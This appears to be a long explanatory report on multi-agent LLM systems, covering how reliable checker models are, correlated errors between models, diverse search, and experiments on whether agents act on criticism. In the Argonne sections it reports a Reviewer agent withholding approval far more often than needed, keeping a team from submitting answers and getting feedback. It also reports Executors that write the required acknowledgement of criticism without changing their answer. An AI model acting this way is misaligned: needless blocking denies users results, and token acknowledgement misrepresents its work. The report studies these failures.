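A checker's error rates don't answer this question on their own, because the actor's success rate matters too. Let p be the share of the actor's attempts that are right, a the checker's true acceptance rate and b its false acceptance rate. Right answers that pass the check make up pa of all attempts. Wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)b. The chance that an approved answer is right is therefore:

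pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the actor makes 1,000 attempts and is right 30 percent of the time, and the checker approves 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. It approves 270 of the 300 right answers and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so 270 of the 410 approved answers are right, or 66 percent. If it approved only 2 percent of wrong answers, it would approve 14 of them, and 95 percent of approved answers would be right.

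On a harder task, where the actor is right 2 percent of the time, the more lenient checker approves 18 right answers and 196 wrong ones. Only 8 percent of the answers it approves are right, although the checker is no worse than before.

| Actor's success rate | Checker approves 20% of wrong answers | Checker approves 2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 95% |
| 2% | 8% | 48% |

Extra attempts don't solve the problem. On the hard task, the lenient checker approves about one attempt in five, so an actor that keeps trying will soon get an answer approved, but that answer will be wrong 92 percent of the time. Approving more of the right answers hardly helps either. In the easier case, if the lenient checker approved all of them, the share of approved answers that are right would rise only from 66 to 68 percent. The ratio a/b matters most, because the odds that an approved answer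 is right equal the actor's original odds multiplied by that ratio.

Two checkers in *Checking the Checkers* show that a stricter checker can make approvals more reliable but require more attempts to get one. A language model checking maths answers approved 83.8 percent of the right ones and 33.6 percent of the wrong ones. If the actor were right 30 percent of the time, 52 percent of the approved answers would be right. AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised checker, approved only 60.8 percent of right answers but just 2.0 percent of wrong ones. With the same actor, 93 percent of its approved answers would be right, but the actor would need about five attempts per approval instead of two. However, the wrong answers in the AceMath test were right answers that researchers had altered, and these may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

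Lu and colleagues use the same reasoning to measure how useful a checker is. Their "verifier gain" is the share of approved answers that are right minus the actor's success rate, which is 36 percentage points in the 66 percent example. It predicted actual improvements well when they paired 12 actors with 12 checkers and allowed up to ten attempts. A checker's overall accuracy can be very misleading, because a checker that rejected every answer on the hard task would be 98 percent accurate but useless.

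The formula can also mislead if a developer measures b with one actor and then uses the checker with another. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B approved 32 percent of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 83 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch because its wrong solutions tend to be consistent, with an early mistake carried through to the end.

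A more capable checker does not necessarily make up for this. Zhou and colleagues found that, on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at checking. On the hardest problems this advantage nearly disappeared, and using GPT-4o as the checker improved the final results little more than using a model with 7 billion parameters.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

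Zhou and colleagues also noticed that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. This helps explain why they reject right answers to hard problems when their own solutions are wrong. It also means a wrong answer gets through when the actor and the checker make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this kind of agreement happens. They used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second, compared with the 33 and 13 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

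A rough calculation shows the effect of a checker repeating the actor's wrong answers. Suppose the checker approves an answer only if it matches the checker's own, and the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the actor gets wrong. If it then picked a wrong answer at random from three, it would approve 17 percent of the actor's mistakes. If it gave the same answer as the actor 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, the rate that Kim and colleagues measured, it would approve 30 percent. If the actor is right 30 percent of the time and the checker approves 90 percent of right answers, the higher rate of agreement lowers the share of approved answers that are right from 70 to 56 percent. If the checker is also wrong on four fifths of the questions that the actor gets wrong, because the same questions are hard for both, the share falls to 45 percent.

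Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less than one might hope. If n checkers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula puts their worth at this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model answering forecasting questions, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together, the ten copies were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which even nine different leading models, used as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

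Such figures depend on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will agree more than chance predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors (forecast minus outcome) of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But two forecasters who said 50 percent every time would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because they faced the same unpredictable events, so these correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are.

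These objections bear on whether AI models are becoming too similar, but they matter less to someone choosing a checker. When both models make the same mistake, the wrong answer gets through, whether the cause is similar training or a tempting wrong option in the question.

### Does a different model make a better checker?

Checking usually helps more when the checker comes from a different model family than the solver. Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families, and found the largest gains across families. Checkers approved more wrong answers when their own written solutions were more similar to the solver's. Models with extensive reasoning training gained the least from checking their own answers but were especially good at checking those from other families. Chang's Thanksgiving plans are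 a small example, in which Claude found broken constraints that GPT-4o and DeepSeek had missed in their own work.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that mistakes overlap more between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture, but also between accurate models, even when they share neither. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

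Choosing a checker is therefore awkward, because the strongest one available may also be the one whose mistakes most resemble a strong actor's. A developer can deal with this by measuring b on the actor's own wrong answers, using a sample of tasks with known solutions. Lu and colleagues' method needs only one round of checking for each pair of models, so comparing several candidates takes fairly little compute.

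The type of task also limits how much a second model can add. In Lu and colleagues' tests, checking helped most with maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where a checker can often test an answer without solving the problem itself. It helped much less with factual questions, because confirming a fact takes almost the same knowledge as recalling it. If neither model knows when a speaker's train leaves, giving the checker the timetable would help more than using a different model.

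## How is broad search combined with careful checking?

A checker can only approve or reject the answers it receives, so a team also needs searchers that come up with different ones. But wide search makes checking harder, because unusual approaches tend to succeed less often than the obvious one. The checker receives more wrong answers and mistakenly approves more of them. Strict checking can also hurt the search. A new approach often looks worse at first than one that agents have already refined, so the checker may reject it before anyone has developed it.

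Most systems respond by separating the two jobs. They give them to different agents, or they search first and check later.

### When it pays to spread out

Suppose a team of ten agents has a problem that only one of two methods can solve. The viable method is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Each agent that uses the viable method has an independent 0.3 chance of solving the problem, and an agent that uses the other method has no chance.

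An agent working alone should choose A. If all ten do so, the team succeeds when A is viable and at least one agent solves the problem. Each agent fails with probability 0.7 even if A is viable, so the team's chance is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 0.68

If six agents use A and four use B, it is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 0.85

| Agents on A | Agents on B | Chance that the team finds a solution |
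|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 68% |
| 9 | 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 2 | 81% |
| 7 | 3 | 84% |
| 6 | 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |

The first agent on B adds nine percentage points, while the tenth agent on A adds less than one, because if A is viable, the other nine have a 96 percent chance of solving the problem without it.

The 85 percent is the chance that at least one agent has a right answer, which the team still has to recognise. Suppose every agent that fails hands in a wrong answer, and the checker approves 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Over many such problems, 54 percent of the approved answers would be right with all ten agents on A, and 47 percent with the six-four split. If the checker approved only 2 percent of wrong answers, the figures would be 92 and 90 percent, so spreading out lowers the share of approved answers that are right by much less when the checker is strict.

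In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher used models like this one to ask why scientists would spread out if each can see that A is more promising. One answer is that they compete for credit. Suppose a prize goes to an agent chosen at random from those that solve the problem. With all ten on A, each has a 6.8 percent chance of winning, but an agent that switched to B would have a 9 percent chance. A second agent would also gain by switching, but a third would not. Competition alone would therefore put eight agents on A and two on B, which gives the team an 81 percent chance of success.

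The main criticism of Kitcher's model is that it unrealistically assumes scientists agree on each method's chances and can see how many people are working on it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, found that the division of labour can get much worse without these assumptions. A lead agent avoids part of the problem because it can count the agents on each method and assign them, but it still has to guess how promising each method is.

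### Copies of one model search in the same places

The calculation also assumes that agents using the same method succeed or fail independently. If they all made the same attempt, ten agents on A would succeed only 21 percent of the time, the same as one agent. A team split between the methods would succeed only 30 percent of the time.

Copies of one model can behave much like this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents based on the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen gave their branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer,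 which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

These are extreme cases because almost nothing distinguished the agents. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and developers, but still to behave more alike than people would.

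Copies do sometimes diverge over a long task, but each one may then get stuck. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, studied agents that spend hours or days proposing solutions, testing them and trying to improve them. Eight runs of the same agent on one programming problem ended with best scores ranging from 68 to 100, and large gaps remained even after much more computation. The researchers had a language model compare the solutions and drew a map that placed similar ones close together. The runs fell into five groups on the map, and most stayed near their early ideas, in regions the researchers call "idea basins".

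The map depends on a language model's judgments of which programs are alike. But on five such maps, the distances agreed with 85 percent of the comparisons the researchers had held back, while a rule based only on which run produced each program agreed with 56 percent. Starting several runs may therefore produce more variety than letting one run continue.

Agents may also find it harder to produce new ideas than to check work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. About two thirds of them ran on Claude models.

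### Using different models as searchers

A developer can make searchers less alike by using different models. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible next steps. The search follows a promising branch, adds new steps at the end, estimates how good they are, and uses the estimates to decide where to look next. If the new steps are nearly identical, the tree grows without exploring anything new.

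SYMPHONY proposes four steps at each point. On a set of basic programming problems, a single small model produced four different proposals less than 20 percent of the time. Three small models from different developers together did so over 80 percent of the time, and accuracy also rose. Adversarial prompts and changes to the randomness of the model's output had little effect. However, the measure can count two proposals as different when they contain the same idea in different words.

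The system also has to decide which model to ask. It gives each one a priority:

average score + α√(ln N / (n + 1))

The average score reflects how good the model's earlier proposals were. N is the number of times the system has chosen any model, n is the number of times it has chosen this one, and α sets the weight of the second term. A model the system has rarely used gets a higher priority, so a few bad proposals at the start don't exclude it for good. When Zhu and colleagues removed this rule, the success rate on WebShop fell from 56 to 48 percent.

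WebShop is the simulated store on which Reflexion made no progress, apparently because the task needs varied exploration. SYMPHONY scored 56 percent there with three small models and 72 percent with three larger ones, compared with 35 percent for Reflexion with GPT-4. The scores for the competing methods come from an earlier paper that used GPT-4 throughout, while SYMPHONY's larger version combined GPT-4 with newer models from Qwen and DeepSeek. Some of the larger version's advantage may therefore come from better models. In another test, on questions that need several facts, the agents learned immediately from the environment whether an answer was right, so the search had a perfect checker.

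In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, Wesley (2026) gave agents from different model families even more freedom. The agents had no leader, chose their own research directions and built up a shared literature. They found new results on five mathematical problems, including a better lower bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős. They also proved theorems explaining how their constructions work, which makes the results easier for mathematicians to check and extend. The results show that such a group can do original work, but not how much the mixture of models contributed.

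### Giving the jobs to different agents

Anthropic's research tool uses different agents for searching and checking. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, so the plan isn't lost if the window fills up. It then starts three to five search agents at once, reads their findings, and decides whether to send out more. Finally, a citation agent matches the finished report's claims to places in the sources.

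In an internal test in 2025, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as searchers scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone. This is presumably a relative gain, which would raise a score of 30 to about 57. The team did best on questions with many independent parts. For instance, it could find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed.

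The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it. Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many. If these averages applied to the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

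Separate searchers also sometimes duplicated each other's work. When the lead agent gave a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one searcher looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others investigated current supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each searcher an objective, a report format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its part of the task.

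The citation agent does only part of a checker's job, because a claim can match its source and still be false. People testing early versions noticed that the searchers tended to choose websites designed to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. To address this, the developers added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions.

Google's AI co-scientist puts much more effort into judging what the search finds. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards an AI co-scientist*. A scientist gives it a research goal, and a Supervisor assigns work to six kinds of agent:

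- The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
- The Reflection agent reviews them for correctness and novelty. Despite its name, this is mainly a checker's job.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate, and rates them with the Elo system used in chess.
- The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps the system remove duplicates.
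- The Evolution agent combines and improves the leading hypotheses.
- The Meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and passes them on to the other agents.

The tournament lets the system rank many hypotheses without deciding whether each one is true. But a bad hypothesis can still come first if the others are worse. The agents all use Google's Gemini models, so they may also be biased towards the same kind of plausible mistake. The hypotheses therefore still need to be tested in the laboratory.

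Laboratory results so far are encouraging but few. Guan and colleagues (2025) tested drugs aimed at three types of target that the system had suggested for treating liver scarring in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Drugs for two of the three reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. In another test, the system's top hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species matched a discovery that José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had made but not yet published. However, their earlier papers contained important parts of the answer, so the system may have connected known facts instead of producing an entirely new idea.

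### Searching first and checking later

The other approach divides the work in time. Cai and colleagues designed fork-and-flush to get an agent out of an idea basin. Four agents start from nothing, and the one with the highest score continues alone. After a third of the computing budget, the system copies this agent's files to four agents with empty chat histories, and the best of them continues alone. The system repeats this step after two thirds of the budget. The twelve parallel runs each get about 6 percent of the budget, or roughly 70 percent in total.

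The researchers tested fork-and-flush on 13 long research and engineering tasks, giving each method the same total budget. On a scale that makes the tasks comparable, one long run averaged 0.47, the best of four independent runs averaged 0.54 and fork-and-flush averaged 0.78. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on every task except a code-breaking one, where the single long run did best.

The method makes two changes, and the researchers also tested each separately on 11 of the tasks:

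| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.45 |
| Clear the chat history only | 0.55 |
| Make parallel copies only | 0.57 |
| Do both | 0.71 |

Clearing the history removes the reasoning that tends to lead the agent back to its old ideas, while the files preserve its progress. Running parallel copies then gives it several chances to find something better. All 13 tasks had an automatic scorer, which made it easy to pick the best copy. If the scorer were unreliable, the system could keep a copy only because it was scored too high, and all later work would build on that copy.

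A mathematical prover applies a similar idea to problems whose answers are harder to judge. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, using GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level maths problems. Independent agents solved 35 percent of them, a team of four solved 57 percent, and the phased organisation solved 78 percent.

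The phased design aims to keep agents from settling on the same idea too soon, as they tend to do when they collaborate throughout. In the exploration phase, the prover looks for alternative lines of reasoning instead of developing only the first. In the checking phase, a team examines each promising answer. Because the team is judging ideas that already exist, agreement among its members can do less damage to the search.

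The percentages correspond to 8 problems solved by independent agents, 13 by the ordinary team and 18 by the phased organisation. The phased organisation's ten-problem lead over independent agents is hard to explain by chance, but its five-problem lead over the ordinary team could plausibly be luck. The solve rates alone also don't separate the effect of better organisation from that of any extra computation. In another set of tasks, Lattimer and colleagues found that ten agents did better as one group on some tasks and as separate teams on others, so the phased design may not be best for every task.

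A lead agent can also carry out phases from written instructions alone. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), a paper about a method for finding the minimum of a function, includes a prompt for managing up to 64 agents. The lead agent must start with very different approaches and avoid telling most agents which one currently looks best. It keeps a register that groups approaches by mathematical idea rather than wording, and moves agents away from overcrowded groups. Agents exchange ideas only after developing them enough to expose their strengths and gaps.

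The team can still lose a good idea when it combines the results. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a mathematics system with separate stages for exploring strategies, constructing proofs and revising them. Within each stage, the system merges candidates with criticisms of them. If most candidates are versions of one idea, a rare strategy may disappear before any agent has explored it properly. The researchers propose grouping strategies by their central idea, then exploring, criticising and merging within each group. A few informal trials suggest this can preserve useful minority ideas.

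In the two-method example, this kind of merging could undo the benefit of the six-four split. If only one of the four agents using B solves the problem, a lead agent that favours the most common approach will see six attempts with A and may discard the only right answer.

### How much should searchers tell one another?

Searchers that share everything can build on each other's discoveries, but they may all follow the same early mistake. Zollman (2007) studied this with simulated scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Each scientist chooses between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. They use whichever currently seems better and share their results with the scientists they are connected to.

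When all the scientists were connected to each other, the group reached agreement faster but was more likely to agree on the worse method. A few unlucky results could convince everyone that the new method was bad and send them back to the familiar one. Nobody would then collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. In a sparser network, unlucky results spread more slowly, so some scientists kept testing the new method.

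*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this advantage appears only when the group is small, each scientist collects little evidence at a time, and the two methods are almost equally good. On easier problems, sharing more results does little harm and makes the group faster.

The information that searchers share also matters. In Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), simulated scientists explore a landscape in which each place is a research approach and its height is how important the findings would be. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have found successful, while "mavericks" avoid approaches that anyone has already tried. The mavericks discovered much more, and adding some to a group of followers helped the followers too. Mavericks still need to know which approaches others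 have tried, and the register in the 64-agent prompt gives a lead agent this kind of information.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's results. They argue that deliberately looking for new approaches, as mavericks do, need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that a mixed group does better. A developer therefore can't assume that a team needs a certain share of mavericks.

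Recent experiments with language models suggest that sharing is more useful when there is a clear measure of progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents without assigned roles shared their work through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a team of communicating agents succeeded as often as a group of independent agents four times its size. Four agents also produced an image classifier of 1,957 bytes, smaller than the best known human solution of 2,461 bytes. But Park and colleagues note that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or progress is hard to measure. This fits the simulations fairly well, since a clear score helps a group tell a real improvement from a lucky result.

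Anthropic compared coordinated and independent agents in a search for security flaws. Forty-five coordinated agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects. They had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings before a separate arbiter decided whether each flaw was real and new. They found 266 flaws. Independent agents running the same model, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21.

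These totals greatly exaggerate the benefit of coordination. The coordinated team used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The team found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 with the smaller budget. The independent agents also had to stay within the core parts of the projects, while the team could search anywhere and made about half its findings outside those parts. Counting only flaws in the core parts, the team would have found about 32 with 6.5 million tokens, compared with the independent agents' 21. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis.

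The two groups had only 12 findings in common, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. But the coordinated team found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws and missed only nine. Most of the difference between the lists comes from flaws that only the team found, many of them in places where the independent agents were not supposed to look.

Coordination changed how the team worked. Its agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular types of flaw, although they had all started with the same instructions. It is hard to tell from the comparison whether this made them more productive, because the team also had more freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find.

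## Why does correct criticism often fail to change the next attempt?

After a checker finds a real mistake (detection), the criticism still has to change the next answer (uptake), and the new answer has to be right (repair).

Suppose the checker in the conference example reports that the main hall has two talks at nine. If the actor acknowledges the message but returns the same timetable, that is detection without uptake. The actor might instead move talk 1 out of the hall and put talk 3 in its place, so the hall still has two talks at nine, which is uptake without repair. The venue's booking system rejects the timetable in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the final result can't tell which step failed, and may switch to a better checker when the actor is ignoring the current one's reports.

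Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published two experiments in 2026 that help separate these steps. Chih-Hsuan Yang worked on both.

### A precise Reviewer whose criticism goes unused

In the July experiment, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, gave 4,181 competition problems from a benchmark called Omni-MATH to four arrangements of the same model, gpt-oss-120b:

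- **One attempt.** A single agent answers once.
- **Single agent with retries.** The agent can submit up to three answers to an evaluator that knows the correct one. After a failure, the evaluator returns a hint.
- **Pipeline.** A Planner breaks the problem down, an Executor writes an answer, and a Reviewer approves it for submission or sends it back with a diagnosis. The team gets up to two rounds of this before each of its three submissions.
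- **Open discussion.** Three equal agents share one current answer. On each turn they all report how confident they are, and the most confident one speaks. Once there is an answer, each agent can approve it, reject it or propose a replacement. The team submits only when all three approve.

| Arrangement | First submission right | Right in the end | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
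|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 | 1.00 |
| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 | 2.19 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 | 1.35 |

The pipeline and the discussion both beat the single agent, but the pipeline used about 8 times as many tokens and the discussion about 13 times as many. On the two easiest of the benchmark's ten difficulty levels, neither team added more than about two percentage points. On levels 6 to 9, the pipeline added 10 to 16 points and the discussion 14 to 20.

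If good reviewing were enough, the pipeline should have done better than the discussion, because its Reviewer's objections were more often correct. The difference came afterwards:

| | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that point to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that draw an objection | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Correct objections that change the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
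| Correct objections that lead to a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |

In the pipeline, two thirds of the Reviewer's correct objections left the answer unchanged. Correct objections changed the answer 2.8 times as often in the discussion, but this explains only part of the gap in repairs, because changed answers were also twice as likely to be right in the discussion (31 percent, against 15 percent in the pipeline).

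One of the pipeline's runs shows both problems. The task was to find the largest starting value that keeps a sequence from growing without limit, and the Executor answered 1. The Reviewer pointed out that slightly larger values also work, and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹). The pipeline submitted 1 anyway and failed. The Reviewer's proposal would have failed too, because the correct answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger.

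In the pipeline, the Reviewer's advice reaches the Executor in a separate field of its prompt, and the Executor can keep its original answer. In the discussion, an agent that objects can propose a replacement, which can become the team's current answer. In one run, the current answer was a list of even numbers up to 1,024. An agent proposed stopping at 1,022, the software replaced the list, and the new answer passed. The 93.5 percent therefore partly reflects the rules of the discussion, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and is a weaker measure of how readily a model accepts criticism.

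These rules also make bad criticism harder to ignore. When an agent wrongly objected to a correct answer, the answer changed 65 percent of the time in the discussion and 20 percent in the pipeline. The final answer was correct after 71 percent of these objections in the discussion and 92 percent in the pipeline. After subtracting the correct answers that review spoiled, the researchers put the gain from internal review at 6.7 percentage points for the discussion and 5.8 for the pipeline. This difference is much smaller than the difference in uptake, so some of the discussion's lead probably came from better answers before the review began.

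### Two attempted fixes

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline, keeping the model, the Reviewer's instructions and the number of attempts the same. In one, the Executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging the Reviewer's criticism. In the other, the software placed the criticism directly beside the current answer in the Executor's working context.

| Version | Right in the end | Uptake of correct criticism |
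|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 85.2% | 33.6% |
| Executor must acknowledge criticism | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| Criticism placed beside the answer | 86.3% | 22.7% |

The paper's appendix gives slightly higher uptake for the two modified versions, 20.0 and 24.7 percent, but the order is the same.

Requiring an acknowledgement made matters worse. The researchers suggest that the Executor could easily comply by writing the acknowledgement without changing its answer.

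The effect of moving the criticism is harder to interpret. The pipeline solved about 46 more problems than before, but its uptake was lower than in the original version and higher only than in the version that required an acknowledgement. The extra solutions therefore can't come just from the Executor following more of the Reviewer's correct objections. The researchers suggest that some problems were now solved earlier, before they could count towards uptake. Letting the original pipeline deliberate for more rounds also raised its accuracy to 86.3 percent, but used 557,000 tokens per problem instead of 422,000. Moving the criticism therefore seems to improve accuracy with fewer tokens than adding rounds, although the reason it works is unclear.

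### A different model reverses the ranking

The researchers repeated the experiment on 835 of the problems, using Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, for the acting agents. The Reviewer was again more precise in the pipeline than in the discussion (88 percent against 72), but its correct objections again had less effect. They changed the pipeline's answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent in the discussion, and led to a right answer less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent.

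But the pipeline solved the most problems, 65.6 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for the single agent with retries and 58.7 percent for the discussion, which made almost six times as many model calls as the pipeline. The discussion's first submissions were right 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent for a single agent that made only one attempt. With this model, the discussion seems to have spoiled more answers than it fixed.

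Part of the reason may be that the discussion picks the most confident agent to speak. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examined this rule and found that the agents in its main test were badly overconfident, stating 79 percent confidence on average when 52 percent of their answers were right. For gpt-oss on maths problems, how the speaker was chosen made little difference. In two tests with Gemma models, picking the most confident agent did 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than picking at random.

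High uptake of criticism therefore does not guarantee a good team. Uptake helps when the criticism is sound and the model can use it to produce a better attempt.

### Some models keep giving the same answer

A single model can also fail to use good feedback, even without a Reviewer or team rules. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models attempted each problem up to ten times. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose for the first few attempts, then levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15 to 25 percent short of that level.

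The researchers then examined the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, never solved. In 63 to 100 percent of these cases, depending on the benchmark, the model failed to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest were due to bad feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. The researchers found no sign that overconfidence or familiarity with the subject was the cause. Discarding answers that had already failed helped, but did not fully solve the problem.

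More recent results vary widely between models. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or required phrases. After each draft, the program listed every rule the text still broke, and the model had up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the rules in 99.8 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 percent, while the small model Qwen3 1.7B did so in 17.4 percent.

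When two models revised the same drafts, originally written by Qwen3 14B, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 85 percent of them right and Qwen3 14B only 16 percent, so size alone does not explain the differences. Depending on the type of rule, 79 to 90 percent of failed runs repeated an earlier draft character for character.

The near-perfect scores suggest that the strongest current models rarely ignore exact instructions such as "delete four words". But a model given a hint about a flawed proof must still work out most of the repair itself, so it may fail even when it tries to use the hint.

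### The Reviewer also controls access to feedback

The second Argonne experiment examined what happens after a team's first answer fails. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues compared teams with and without role prompts, and found that the prompts made agents specialise but did not improve the teams' first answers. They tested gemma-4, gpt-oss and Llama-3.3 on up to 1,600 Omni-MATH problems, and also tested the first two models on 574 college science problems.

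Each team had six cycles, and each of its three agents wrote once per cycle. If the third agent (the Reviewer, in the team with roles) approved the current answer, the software sent it to an evaluator that had the correct answer. A pass ended the run, and after a fail, all three agents received a hint. If the third agent did not approve, the team went on to the next cycle with no new outside information.

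The researchers measured recovery, the share of runs that ended with a right answer among those whose first graded answer was wrong. When both teams could receive feedback, the team without roles recovered more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark. With gemma-4, both teams' first answers were wrong on the same 236 competition problems. The team without roles recovered 89 of these that the team with roles did not, while the team with roles recovered 4 that the other team did not. Final accuracy over all 1,600 problems was 92.1 percent without roles and 84.6 percent with them.

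The submission logs suggest why. The table covers the Omni-MATH runs in which the first graded answer was wrong:

| Model | Submissions per run, with roles | Submissions per run, without roles | Runs with roles that never submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 1.27 | 3.20 | 84 of 316 |
| gpt-oss | 2.10 | 3.53 | 51 of 463 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 205 of 276 |

Under its prompt, the Reviewer could not approve an answer in a cycle that had just received a fail, but this rule explains only 19 percent of its refusals with gemma-4. More than half of the refusals came before the team had submitted anything. In later cycles where it was free to approve, the Reviewer still refused 75 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the third agent in the team without roles. The researchers think an agent told to criticise will probably go looking for flaws.

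Many of these refusals may well have been justified, since the first answer that the evaluator graded in these runs was wrong. But a justified refusal doesn't help if the team can't find the right answer by itself. In a version of the experiment without roles or feedback, gemma-4 never changed its answer in 84.5 percent of the runs that began with a wrong one, so it usually needed feedback that an answer had failed before it would try another.

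### Submitting every answer

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the Reviewer's control by keeping the role prompts unchanged but having the software submit the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. They ran this version once, with gemma-4 on 400 competition problems. Recovery rose from 19.8 to 61.3 percent, and final accuracy from 81.8 to 91.0 percent. The team without roles had a recovery rate of 54.9 percent on the same problems, which is too close to 61.3 to show a difference.

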